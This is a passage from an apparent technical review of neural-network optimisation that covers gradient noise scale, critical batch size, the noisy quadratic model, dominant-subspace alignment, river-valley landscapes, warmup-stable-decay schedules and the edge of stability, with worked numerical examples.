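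Calculating tr(HΣ) for a large network takes a lot of computation, so most people use a simplified noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|². Estimating it takes almost no extra computation when many processors share a batch. Noise adds tr(Σ)/B to the expected squared length of a gradient averaged over B examples, so comparing the squared lengths of the individual processors' gradients with that of their average gives estimates of both tr(Σ) and |G|².

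The simplified version is exact only if all curvatures are equal, an assumption that McCandlish and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. In the bowl, with single-example noise variances of 100 and 1, the two versions can differ a hundredfold:

| Position | Best step size without noise | Noise scale | Simplified noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (0.01, 1) | 0.02 | 99 | 50.5 |
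| (0, 1) | 1 | 10,001 | 101 |

On the valley floor, at (0, 1), the gradient points along the flat direction, while most of the noise lies along the steep one. The simplified version ignores how much that noise raises the loss, so its value is far too low.

The full version also has a weakness, because it accounts for only one step. With a batch of 10,001 examples, it gives a step size of 0.5 on the valley floor, which is 25 times the stability limit. That step halves the expected loss, but a second step of the same size would multiply the error in the steep direction by −49.

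Despite these problems, the simplified noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within roughly an order of magnitude on most of the tasks that McCandlish and colleagues tried. The tasks ranged from image classification to game playing, with critical batch sizes from 20 to more than ten million. The curvature-weighted noise scale was more accurate than the simplified one for a classifier of house-number photographs trained with SGD.

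### Tests on language models

Newer measurements on language models are less favourable. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) directly measured the critical batch size of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They started several short runs from a saved checkpoint, each with a different batch size, and trained each on 2 billion tokens. When they multiplied the batch size by k, they multiplied the step size by √k, the usual rule for Adam. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses at smaller batch sizes.

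By this measure, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The simplified noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend. Noise concentrated in steep directions could make the estimate too low, as on the valley floor of the bowl. But the derivation assumes SGD, and the models were trained with Adam, which rescales the gradient, so unequal curvature may not be the whole explanation.

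In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded the simplified noise scale in 433 runs, including GPT-style language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters. The noise scale tended to be larger than the critical batch size for image classifiers and smaller than it for language models and image generators. They defined the critical batch size by allowing only a 20% loss of efficiency, which gives a smaller value than the 2018 definition, so the stricter definition cannot explain why the noise scale fell below it. *OpenGNS* supports the direction of Merrill and colleagues' finding but not necessarily its size.

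The noise scale also depends on the step size used during the measurement. In one language-model setting, Aach and colleagues found that it varied by nearly a factor of 10 when they raised the step size 8-fold and 16-fold. The steady-state formula suggests that a small step size inflates the simplified noise scale. Once fluctuations supply most of the gradient, the mean squared slope along a direction is λ²v, which is roughly proportional to η/B, and the simplified noise scale divides by this quantity. Well-tuned runs nevertheless had similar noise scales throughout training, even when their batch sizes differed by a factor of 16, and model size had little effect on it at a given loss.

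*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the simplified noise scale as a useful intuition for where returns diminish, not as an exact estimate. Its qualitative prediction that the useful batch size should grow during training has held up better. The reason for the growth is that the gradient shrinks, so noise makes up more of each gradient estimate. When Merrill and colleagues doubled the batch twice during training, the 1-billion-parameter model reached a slightly better loss than in the original run, with 43% fewer steps. According to *LIBRA* (2026), developers already increase the batch by hand. Llama 3 trained with batches of 4, then 8, then 16 million tokens, and DeepSeek-V3 increased its batch from 3,072 to 15,360 sequences.

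It is less clear how the step size should change with the batch size. McCandlish and colleagues found that for plain SGD, the best step size rose linearly with the batch size and then leveled off, as predicted. For Adam and a similar optimizer, it at first grew as a power of the batch size, with an exponent between 0.5 and 1 depending on the task.

Later results for Adam disagree about how fast the best step size grows with batch size. In *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026), the best step size after 5 billion tokens was 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01 for batch sizes of 32, 128 and 512. That is a tenfold rise where a square-root rule would give a fourfold one, though the tested step sizes were too far apart to measure the rise precisely. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found a rise slower than the square root in a model with 30 million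 parameters.

When the batch grows during a run, it may be best to keep the step size constant. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that raising the batch from 2 to 6 million tokens beat a fixed batch of 4 million, and that raising the step size along with it brought no further gain. This fits the steady-state formula. Tripling the batch at a constant step size cuts the noise loss to a third without slowing progress along the flat directions, and a larger step size would undo part of that reduction.

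### When curvature sets the pace and when noise does

Putting the decay of the initial error together with the build-up of noise gives the expected loss along one direction after t steps:

(1 − ηλ)^(2t) · initial loss + (1 − (1 − ηλ)^(2t)) · ηc/(2(2 − ηλ))

A larger step size usually shrinks the first term faster but always raises the second. Summing over all directions gives the noisy quadratic model, which *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses to predict how optimizers respond to batch size. In that paper's model, the curvatures are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10,000, the single-example noise covariance equals the Hessian, and the target loss is 0.01.

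With these values, noise leaves a loss of about 2.4η/B when η is small. For a batch of one example, a fixed step size must therefore stay below about 0.004 for the loss to reach the target, although curvature alone would allow up to 2. The maximum step size grows in proportion to the batch size until, at a few hundred examples, curvature becomes the tighter limit. Beyond that, larger batches save few steps. In two small image classifiers trained with plain SGD, Zhang and colleagues also observed that the best step size rose linearly with batch size and then levelled off.

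The model also predicts when momentum helps. When the step size is small, momentum with coefficient β multiplies the noise loss by 1/(1 − β), the same factor by which it speeds up progress along the flat directions. At small batch sizes, the step size must shrink to compensate, which cancels the speedup, but at large batch sizes noise matters little and the speedup remains. Experiments on four image classifiers and a small transformer matched these predictions.

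Noise becomes less of an obstacle if the step size can change during the run. Take the bowl with noise variances of 100 and 1, and start on the valley floor at (0, 1):

| Schedule | Steps | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.5 |
| η = 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
| η = 0.01 | 300 | 0.504 |
| η = 0.01 for 300 steps, then 0.001 for 30 | 330 | 0.031 |
| η = 0.001 throughout | 330 | 0.285 |

After 300 steps at the larger step size, the error in the flat direction has almost gone, but the loss is about as high as it was at the start because of fluctuations in the steep direction. Thirty steps at a smaller step size then remove most of these fluctuations, because even small steps quickly shrink error in the steep direction. Starting with the smaller step size would have left most of the error in the flat direction.

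Zhang and colleagues searched numerically for the best step-size schedules in their model. These schedules kept the step size large for most of the run and then lowered it roughly exponentially, similar to the warmup-stable-decay schedules used for many language models. With small batches, the optimized schedules came close to the theoretical minimum number of examples, which is 500,000 for this target, but with large batches they gave no improvement over a fixed step size. Averaging the parameters over recent steps also reduces the loss caused by noise, and it too helped mainly at small batch sizes.

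A model with a fixed Hessian omits much of what happens in a network but can still be useful for forecasting. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that, in practice, a quadratic trained with SGD adequately described networks trained with Adam when its scaling parameters were suitably chosen. The system does not yet explicitly model repeated passes over the same data or mixtures of different data.

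### Why the greedy step is too small

The first step of the successful schedule nearly doubled the loss, so no rule that selects steps by the next value of the loss would have chosen that schedule. At the valley floor, the formula for the best single step gives a step size of about 0.0001 for a batch of one example. With a longer step, the extra noise along the steep direction would raise the loss by more than the extra progress along the flat direction would lower it.

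If the optimizer keeps choosing the best step size for each single step, the step size is soon about 0.0002 times the mean squared error in the flat direction, so it shrinks as training proceeds. The expected loss is about 0.45 after 330 steps and takes roughly 38,000 steps to reach 0.031.

*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) shows that short-horizon bias needs both noise and unequal curvature. On a quadratic without noise, choosing the step size and momentum greedily at every step is equivalent to conjugate gradients and therefore optimal. If all directions have the same curvature and the same noise, the greedy step size is the best one for plain SGD, even over a long run. When noise and unequal curvature are both present, reducing fluctuations in the steep directions now conflicts with reducing the loss along the flat ones later.

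The conflict also affects automatic tuning. Wu and colleagues trained real networks with algorithms that adjusted the step size to lower the loss over a short horizon. Even with a horizon of 100 steps, the algorithms set the step size too small by several orders of magnitude and did much worse than a fixed step size tuned by hand.

McCandlish and colleagues list the same bias among the caveats to their noise scale. This bias is one reason to trust batch sizes measured by continuing training, as Merrill and colleagues did, more than those calculated from a single point.

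### Is the noise proportional to the Hessian?

Several of these results, including the hundredfold larger noise loss in the steep direction, depend on the assumption that noise is proportional to curvature. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual argument for this assumption, which applies to losses such as cross-entropy. Near a minimum the average gradient is nearly zero, so the noise covariance is close to the average outer product of single-example gradients. If the model's probabilities match the true ones, that average is the Fisher information matrix, a standard statistical measure of how much the data reveal about the parameters. At the true parameters, the Fisher information equals the Hessian.

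The two-class case shows how this works. If the model predicts label 1 with probability p, the gradient with respect to the logit difference is p − 1 when the label is 1 and p when it is 0. If label 1 really occurs with probability p, the mean squared gradient is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

which is exactly the curvature.

Gradient noise no longer matches curvature once a network has memorized its training set. Suppose every label is 1. An example with predicted probability p = 0.9 then has a squared gradient of 0.01 and a curvature of 0.09, while one with p = 0.99 has a squared gradient of 0.0001 and a curvature of 0.0099. The squared gradient differs by a factor of 100 and the curvature by only about 9, so noise rises roughly as the square of curvature.

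*On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) raises essentially this objection. The labels in a training set are fixed, so the model matches them perfectly only if it gives each one a probability of 1, which takes infinitely large weights. The objection is strongest for image classifiers that fit every example. A language model is trained on similar contexts followed by different tokens, so it can come close to the true probabilities without giving any one token a probability of 1.

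They also argue that no universal constant can relate the Hessian to the noise covariance, because multiplying the loss by ten multiplies the Hessian by ten but the covariance by a hundred. The two can still be proportional for a particular loss. In the linear model with label errors of variance τ², the single-example noise covariance at the minimum is exactly τ² times the Hessian, and τ² changes with the scale of the loss, as the units require.

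Their alternative considers a fully connected layer. Replacing one example with a similar one of the same class changes the layer's input slightly, and a small change in the weights would have the same effect on its output. The difference between two minibatch gradients is then approximately a sum of single-example Hessians, each multiplied by such a weight change. If these weight changes are spread equally over all directions, the noise covariance is proportional to the average of the squared single-example Hessians. The full Hessian is the average of the unsquared ones.

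Gradient noise depends on the average squared curvature across examples, so it can differ even when the average curvatures are the bowl's 100 and 1. If every example has curvatures of exactly 100 and 1, the average squares are 10,000 and 1, and noise grows as the square of curvature. If instead each example has a curvature of 101 along a single direction, which is the steep direction for 100 of every 101 examples and the flat direction for the other, the average curvatures are still 100 and 1. But the average squares are now 10,100 and 101, so noise is proportional to curvature. Rare tokens in Kunstner and Bach's linear language model resemble the second case, in that their directions are flat because few examples involve them.

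Zhang, Yang and Tu prove that if noise follows a power of curvature within a layer, the exponent lies between 1 and 2. The proof applies late in training, near a minimum. It assumes that no single-example Hessian has negative eigenvalues, that the matched examples are very similar, and that correlations between different examples are negligible. Strictly, the bounds constrain the exponent only when the power law covers a wide range of curvatures.

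The measured exponents fell in this range. In single fully connected layers, a power law closely fitted the 1,000 steepest directions, with an exponent near 1 for squared error and up to about 1.4 for cross-entropy, although the Fisher argument predicts exactly 1 for cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, the examples with the largest curvature also tended to curve along the steepest directions of the full Hessian. Giving every example the same largest eigenvalue removed this link and moved the exponent towards 1.

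However, the exponent fell from layer to layer towards the output, changed with batch size and step size, and did not describe all the layers jointly.

The noisy quadratic model also assumes that noise and curvature share the same eigenvectors. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang, Yang and Tu measured the correlation between the noise along different Hessian eigenvectors, which would be zero if the eigenvectors were shared exactly. Among the 100 steepest directions, the average size of the correlation was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation of the noise, so the alignment is real but incomplete. A more standard measure sometimes showed no better alignment than the random rotation, which Zhang, Yang and Tu attribute to the heavy weight that measure gives to a few noise correlations involving the steepest directions.

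Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that the covariance of the gradient noise matched the Hessian closely in a convolutional network and moderately well in a transformer. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a positive correlation between the two in various layers of image-generating models.

The choice of step size depends on the exponent that relates noise variance to curvature. Suppose the bowl's flat direction again has noise variance 1, but the variance grows as curvature to the power 1.4. The steep direction then has a noise variance of about 630, and a step size of 0.01 leaves a loss of 3.2 there instead of 0.5. Reducing that loss to 0.5 requires a step size of about 0.0027, which makes progress along the flat direction nearly four times slower.

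## Why steep directions oscillate while flat ones make the progress

When gradient noise keeps the parameters fluctuating along steep directions, most of the gradient comes from these fluctuations, even though the progress comes from flat directions. Researchers noticed in 2018 that the gradient lies mostly along steep directions, before they knew the cause, and at first it seemed to mean that networks learn mainly along those directions.

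### A gradient made of steep directions

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how much of the gradient lies in the dominant subspace, the span of the few steepest Hessian eigenvectors. They used one eigenvector per class in the data, so ten for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They divided the squared length of the gradient's projection onto this subspace by the squared length of the whole gradient. This fraction started small but soon rose to nearly 1 in a fully connected network, a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18. They trained all three with SGD but measured the gradient on the whole training set.

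Nearly all of the gradient lay in ten directions, though the fully connected network has about 90,000 parameters. After roughly the first hundred steps, the dominant subspace changed only slowly, while the span of the next ten eigenvectors kept drifting. Gur-Ari and colleagues concluded that learning may happen in a tiny subspace. They argued that a small step lowers the loss by about η|g|², where g is the gradient, so dropping a component with 1% of the gradient's squared length should reduce the progress by only about 1%.

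For a wider range of cases, including networks trained with Adam or on random labels, they measured the cosine of the angle between g and Hg, which averaged between 0.86 and 0.99. This evidence is weaker, because the cosine is 1 whenever the gradient lies along a single eigenvector, even a flat one, as it does at (0, 1) in the bowl with curvatures 100 and 1.

In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues found the same concentration in a ResNet-32 without batch normalization. After 9,000 steps, almost 99% of the average squared length of its minibatch gradients was in a few directions, which nearly coincided with the Hessian's outlier eigenvectors. Batch normalization greatly reduced the concentration.

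They gave two reasons why outliers slow training. Outliers limit the step size, and a gradient concentrated in steep directions has almost no component along the flat ones, which contain much of the path to the final parameters. Without batch normalization, the gradient was almost perpendicular to that path.

On a quadratic, the second reason applies only if the optimizer rescales every gradient to a fixed length. Under plain SGD, each direction moves independently, so the concentration results from unequal curvature but does not itself slow training.

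### Training in one subspace at a time

If learning happens in the dominant subspace, a network should still learn when its updates stay inside that subspace. *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (Song, Ahn and Yun, 2024) tested this on three small problems: a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a transformer on 1,000 sentences from SST2, a collection of positive and negative film reviews. All three experiments used squared error and a constant step size.

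Each run began with ordinary SGD. At every step, Song and colleagues divided the length of the gradient's projection onto the dominant subspace by the gradient's full length. They switched to projected updates once a moving average of this ratio exceeded 0.95, which corresponds to about 90% of the gradient's squared length. After the switch, they recomputed the dominant subspace at every step.

Updates projected onto the dominant subspace stopped reducing the loss, which eventually rose slowly. Updates projected onto the bulk subspace, the span of all the other eigenvectors, worked as well as ordinary SGD, even though the projection removed most of each update. When the projection began, training accuracy was only about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, so both were still far from fully trained. Experiments with cross-entropy loss and standard architectures also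 gave the same result for the dominant subspace.

A second experiment identified the cause. After 20,000 steps of training the MNIST network with SGD, Song and colleagues replaced SGD with full-batch descent, and the ratio dropped almost immediately to nearly 0. The opposite exchange raised it to nearly 1 just as fast. Full-batch training from the start kept the ratio near 0, yet it followed almost the same path through parameter space as SGD. Smaller batches, or artificial noise added to full-batch updates, increased the alignment. In these runs, then, gradient noise caused the alignment. (Full-batch descent can also align with the dominant subspace near the stability limit, by a different mechanism.)

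### A valley with two minibatches

Song and colleagues reproduced the effect with a loss that has only two parameters:

L = (1000x² + y²)/2

The training set has two minibatches, with losses L + 100xy and L − 100xy, whose average is L. With η = 0.0001, a step on a randomly chosen minibatch gives

new x = 0.9x ∓ 0.01y
new y = 0.9999y ∓ 0.01x

From (1, 1), the first term alone would shrink x to 0.023 in about 36 steps. After that, the random kicks of ±0.01y keep x from settling. While y is near 1, the steady-state formula gives x a variance of 1/1,900, so x is typically about 0.023 from the valley floor. The slope along x there is about 23, compared with 1 along y. The steep direction therefore accounts for 99.8% of the squared gradient, although only movement along y can still make lasting progress.

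Near y = 1, the descent along x removes about 0.05 from the expected loss at each step, and the next random kick adds it back. Progress along y removes only 0.0001 per step, but nothing cancels it. The argument from η|g|² fails here because it includes the loss removed along x but omits the loss that noise adds back.

The example also reproduces the abrupt changes in alignment. Each full-batch step shrinks x by 10%, so the slope along x falls below the slope along y after about 30 steps. From the valley floor, a single minibatch step moves x by 0.01 and raises the slope along x to 10. The ratio that Song and colleagues measured then jumps from 0 to 0.995.

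We can also calculate what projection does. Suppose that y = 1 and x is fluctuating at its usual size when the switch occurs:

| Parameters that move | Expected loss at the switch | Expected loss 10,000 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Only x | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Only y | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Moving only y does worse than ordinary SGD here because x stays where it was at the switch, whereas under ordinary SGD the kicks to x weaken as y shrinks. In the real networks, bulk updates did about as well as SGD. The steep directions may have held a smaller share of the loss there, or they may have turned enough during training for bulk updates to correct the old errors.

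### When a step helps one subspace and harms the other

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, worked out for general quadratics when a projected step lowers the expected loss. Write eᵢ for the error along direction i, λᵢ for the curvature and cᵢ for the variance of the minibatch noise. A step confined to a subspace lowers the expected loss exactly when η is below

2Σλᵢ²eᵢ² / (Σλᵢ³eᵢ² + Σλᵢcᵢ)

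where the sums cover the directions in that subspace. The limit is twice the best single step size for the subspace. Strong noise and high curvature both lower it, so it is usually much smaller for the dominant subspace than for the bulk. Between the two limits, dominant updates raise the expected loss while bulk updates lower it.

In the two-minibatch example, the limits depend strongly on the distance from the valley floor:

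| Position | Limit for steps along x | Limit for steps along y |
|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 1) | 0.00002 | 1 |
| (0.023, 1) | 0.0001 | 0.32 |
| (1, 1) | 0.002 | 0.0002 |

At (0.01, 1), the step size of 0.0001 is above the limit along x but below the limit along y, so a step along x raises the expected loss by 0.04, while a step along y lowers it by 0.0001. At x's typical distance of 0.023 from the valley floor, the limit along x equals the step size, so a step along x leaves the expected loss unchanged. Dominant updates therefore raise the expected loss when x is closer to the floor than usual and lower it when x is further away. High on the valley wall, at (1, 1), the limit along x is higher than the limit along y because the steep slope far exceeds its noise.

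Deng and colleagues prove that this reversal requires the gradient to lie almost entirely in the dominant subspace. The alignment at which the reversal occurs approaches 1 as the gap between dominant and bulk curvatures widens. Their explanation also applies only before training converges, because noise can outweigh the slope in the bulk too when little loss remains.

In their analysis, step size also affects the alignment itself. When alignment is low, it is expected to fall if the step size is below a critical value and rise if it is above. This critical value changes during training. When alignment is very close to 1, it is expected to fall whatever the step size. In a run with a constant step size and large initial errors in the steep directions, alignment therefore falls as those errors shrink, then rises and settles at a level set by noise.

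That level depends on how noise varies with curvature. With equal noise in every direction and small steps, the dominant subspace's share of the squared gradient equals its share of the sum of the eigenvalues. If ten eigenvalues are 100 and 10,000 are 0.1, each group sums to 1,000, so the dominant subspace contains half the squared gradient. If noise variance is instead proportional to curvature, the shares are proportional to the squared eigenvalues, and the dominant subspace contains 99.9%.

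The ResNet-32 without batch normalization looks more like the second case. Its flat directions accounted for almost half of the spectrum's absolute mass, but nearly all of the gradient lay along its ten steepest directions. This suggests that its noise was much stronger along steep directions, although the comparison is rough because the formula assumes a quadratic loss and a steady state.

Deng and colleagues simulated models with 500 parameters, 50 of them in the dominant subspace, and saw both phases at every curvature gap they tried. Their results on alignment are harder to apply to real classifiers because the proofs assume that the number of dominant directions grows in proportion to the number of parameters, while classifiers often have only about one per class. The condition for lowering the loss does not depend on the number of dominant directions. In Gur-Ari and colleagues' networks,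 the alignment was low from the start, so the first phase may have been absent or very short.

### A river at the bottom of the valley

In a bowl, the valley floor is straight and ends at a minimum. In 2024, Wen and colleagues proposed a more general shape for language models, in which the floor can bend and keeps descending. They call the floor a river and define it as a curve along which the gradient always points along the flattest Hessian eigenvector. All directions perpendicular to the river are mountain directions. A simple example is

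L = γx²/2 − y

where the river is the line x = 0 and the loss falls steadily as y increases.

The main assumptions concern the region around the river. The curvature must exceed some positive γ in every mountain direction and be close to zero, though possibly negative, along the river. The largest curvature, γ_max, must be finite. The slope must never be zero, and the direction of the river must change slowly.

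Under these assumptions, full-batch gradient descent that starts on the river stays close to it. After k steps, it has moved about as far as gradient flow confined to the river would move in time ηk. Doubling the step size therefore doubles the speed, as long as the steps remain stable.

For SGD, Wen and colleagues add the assumptions that the river is straight, that there is no noise along it, and that the noise has the same variance σ² in each of the d − 1 mountain directions. The expected loss is then approximately

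river loss after time ηk + (d − 1)ησ²/2

The second term is the hill loss, caused by fluctuations up the valley walls. (For small steps, the steady-state formula gives half this value, but the argument needs only that the hill loss is proportional to η.)

Both the hill loss and the speed along the river grow in proportion to η, which explains why a good run can look bad for a long time. Write the hill loss as Cη and let the river have a constant slope s. Each step lowers the river loss by ηs², so once the fluctuations have settled, the loss relative to a start on the river is

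η(C − s²k)

With C = 100 and s = 0.1, a run with η = 0.01 is 0.5 above its starting loss after 5,000 steps, while a run with η = 0.001 is only 0.05 above. But the first run has reduced the loss along the river by 0.5, and the second by only 0.05. If both runs then quickly drop their step size to near zero, the hill loss disappears and the first run ends 0.45 below the second. Without the drop, the first run's loss would stay higher until step 10,000.

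During the decay, Wen and colleagues reduce the step size as η/(2 + jηγ), where j counts the steps since the decay began. They prove that the hill loss shrinks at least in proportion to the step size while the parameters continue down the river. The size of the drop depends on the step size before the decay, not on how long the constant phase lasted.

### Warmup, a long constant phase and a short decay

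Wen and colleagues developed this theory to explain warmup-stable-decay schedules, in which the step size rises at the start, stays constant for most of the run and falls quickly at the end. The loss often looks disappointing during the constant phase and then drops sharply during the decay. The traditional cosine schedule lowers the step size gradually along half a cosine wave, so developers must fix the length of the run in advance. With a constant phase, they can keep training indefinitely and branch off a short decay whenever they need a finished model.

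The warmup keeps the step size small early in training, when sharpness in language models can be high and a step size that is safe later can be too large. When Zhou and colleagues severely shortened the warmup, the loss consistently spiked and then stalled near the end of the warmup. They suggest that larger peak step sizes need proportionally longer warmups.

Under the river-valley theory, the model also makes progress along the river during the decay, so discarding the decayed model and resuming from the checkpoint before the decay wastes computation. Wen and colleagues' variant, WSD-S, resumes from the decayed model and returns to the high step size at once. They tested it on models with 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, a text collection, in batches of 4 million tokens. One run produced finished models at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, with about 10% of the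 training time spent on decay.

The validation losses of these models differed by at most 0.006 from those of separate cosine runs planned for each length, which need 350 billion tokens in total instead of 200 billion. With the same total computation, WSD-S did slightly better than the standard method of returning to the earlier checkpoint, except in the smallest test. Varying the decay from 8% to 12% of the run hardly changed the results, but starting it just after a spike in the loss raised the final loss by 0.01 or more.

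In a more direct test of hidden progress, Wen and colleagues trained 0.6-billion-parameter models for 50 billion tokens, some with WSD-S and some with a cosine schedule, and then for another 50 billion with either schedule. Models that had started with WSD-S reached a lower loss in the second half under either schedule. Using WSD-S throughout gave a loss 0.04 lower than two cosine cycles. This fits the theory, because a cosine schedule uses small step sizes for much of training and so should make less progress along the river.

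It is harder to explain why single runs with the two kinds of schedule ended with almost the same loss. Leaving out warmup, the average step size is about 55% of the peak for a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of its peak, and about 93% for a run with one short decay. If distance along the river is proportional to the sum of the step sizes, the run with the short decay should travel 1.7 times as far. One possible reason for the similar losses is that moderately steep directions need longer to settle than a short decay allows, so the gradual cosine decay makes up for some of its slower progress.

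### Momentum in a river valley

The original theorem for full-batch descent guarantees that the parameters follow the river only if the learning rate η is below γ/(2γ_max²). In a valley whose mountain curvatures range from about 0.5 to 100, this limit is 0.000025. In 2026, *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* raised the limit to nearly 2/γ_max, which is 0.02 in this valley and is also the limit for a bowl with the same maximum curvature.

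The paper also analyses momentum, in a form that moves along a running average m of past gradients:

new m = βm + (1 − β)∇L(w)
new w = w − η · new m

It proves that momentum raises the largest usable step size to about

(1 + β)/(1 − β) · 2/γ_max

which is 19 times the limit without momentum for β = 0.9. At a given step size, however, momentum hardly changes the speed along the river. The tenfold speed-up calculated earlier for β = 0.9 does not contradict this, because that version of the update lacks the factor 1 − β, so the same η there means a step ten times as large. In both versions, momentum helps by damping oscillations across the valley, which makes larger steps possible.

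Momentum can also be too strong. On a two-parameter loss with a winding valley, momentum with β = 0.999 failed at every step size tried, because an average over so many old gradients changes direction too slowly to follow the bends.

The authors then trained a language model with 20 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, using SGD with momentum:

| Step size | β | Validation loss |
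|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 2.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.065 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 2.073 |
| 1 | 0 | Diverged |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.781 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.783 |

At a step size of 0.1, momentum made almost no difference. Its benefit came from making a step size of 1 usable, as the theory predicts.

The size of the effect agrees less well with the prediction. A curve fitted to the largest usable step sizes implies that β = 0.9 raised the limit about 4.6-fold, not the predicted 19-fold. With Adam, the corresponding curve rises by only about a third. The paper attributes the difference to bends and curvature in the river and to gradient noise. Noise is a plausible cause because this form of momentum raises the limit set by curvature but leaves the hill loss at small step sizes almost unchanged.

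### How well the picture fits language models

To look for a valley directly, Wen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters at a constant step size and saved it after 20 and 25 billion tokens. Along the straight line between the two sets of parameters, the loss fell and then rose, like a cross-section of a valley. In a second run, they let the step size decay from 20 billion tokens, and the loss along the corresponding line fell smoothly. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) found the same two patterns in two types of model, one of which was not a transformer.

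These tests show that the parameters fluctuate across steep walls during the constant phase, but an ordinary noisy bowl would produce the same patterns. If two checkpoints have independent fluctuations of equal size, their midpoint has half the variance and therefore half the hill loss, so the loss dips there even without a bending river or a clear gap between steep and flat curvatures. The optimized schedules for the noisy quadratic model also kept the step size high and lowered it late, even though its bowl is fixed.

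Schedule-free training gets the same averaging effect by averaging parameters instead of relying on a planned decay. *Through the River* (2025) analyses this method using the river-valley picture, and notes that other researchers have described much the same shape as an ill-conditioned valley, a basin or a ravine.

A sharp drop in the loss during the decay is not enough evidence on its own, because developers often change the data at the same time. MiniLingua, a small open language model for European languages, was trained on a higher share of high-quality text, 30%, during its decay phase. *MiniLingua* (2025) attributes the drop to this change, but the run cannot separate its effect from that of the smaller step size. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparisons by changing the schedule but not the data.

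Measured Hessians do not strictly satisfy the theory's assumptions, which allow only one flat direction and require positive curvature in all the others. Language models have many negative eigenvalues, and Meterez and colleagues found a long tail of small ones with no clear gap near zero. Wen and colleagues suggest that a river could have several dimensions, but they leave the proof to future work, and their definition would still need a way to separate the river from the mountains. With a continuous range of curvatures, the boundary depends on the length of the run. After k steps, it lies at a curvature of about 1/(ηk).

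Nor does the valley keep its shape. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* reports that sharpness rises during the decay, as if the valley narrowed into a tunnel. The model in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) allows for such a change by letting the steepness of the walls vary along the river:

L = c(y) + ½a(y)x²

Here c(y) is the height of the river and a(y) is the curvature across it. If x fluctuates with variance v, the average slope along the river is c′(y) + ½a′(y)v. When the valley narrows downstream, the second term is positive and pushes the parameters back towards wider stretches. For small steps with gradient noise of variance σ² along x, this push is about ησ²a′/(4a). If a = e^y and the river descends with slope 0.1, progress stops when ησ² reaches 0.4. At that point, increasing the step size no longer speeds up progress, while decaying it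 lets the parameters enter the narrower part.

*Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* supports this account of the dominant subspace. The paper derives a correction for the average effect of fluctuations along the steepest directions. Adding this correction to full-batch descent made sharpness evolve more like it does under SGD, so these fluctuations can change the path of training even if they do not lower the loss directly.

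However, sharpness does not always rise when the step size falls. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the large eigenvalues in a ResNet-32 shrank substantially after the step size dropped at step 40,000, and the new spectrum remained stable. As a classifier becomes more confident, p(1 − p) shrinks, which could outweigh the effect of weaker fluctuations, but they did not test this explanation.

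## What happens when the step size reaches the stability limit

On a fixed quadratic, gradient descent diverges once the step size exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness. In a network, sharpness changes as the parameters move, and during full-batch training it tends to rise until it reaches 2 divided by the step size. Training then continues, even though the quadratic approximation predicts divergence.

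### Sharpness climbs to 2/η

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues trained many networks with full-batch gradient descent at a fixed step size η and tracked their sharpness. One was a fully connected network with two hidden layers, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01. Its sharpness rose to 2/η = 200. Just past that value, the parameters began to jump back and forth along the steepest eigenvector, and the jumps grew longer, as they would on a bowl. After about 215 steps, the jumps were large enough to make the loss spike. The loss then came back down, whereas on a bowl it would have grown without limit. It kept falling over longer periods, with many short rises, while sharpness hovered at or just above 200.

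Cohen and colleagues call the rise in sharpness progressive sharpening and the state that follows it the edge of stability. They found both in convolutional networks, a small transformer and deep linear networks. With momentum, sharpness rose to a different stability limit, which is above 2/η for heavy-ball momentum and below it for Nesterov momentum. Sharpening was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks.

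Cutting η from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run made sharpness start climbing again immediately, and it stopped at the new limit of 300. This showed that the larger step size had been holding sharpness down.

Staying below the limit throughout training would be very slow. For a VGG image classifier with batch normalization, Cohen and colleagues followed gradient flow numerically and saw sharpness rise from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To remain stable all the way, the step size would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, for which the sharpness limit is 12.5, training took 329 steps. The step sizes in the fast run add up to 3.5 times as much as in the slow one, so the fast run made less progress per unit of step size, but it needed fewer steps because its step size was 178 times as large.

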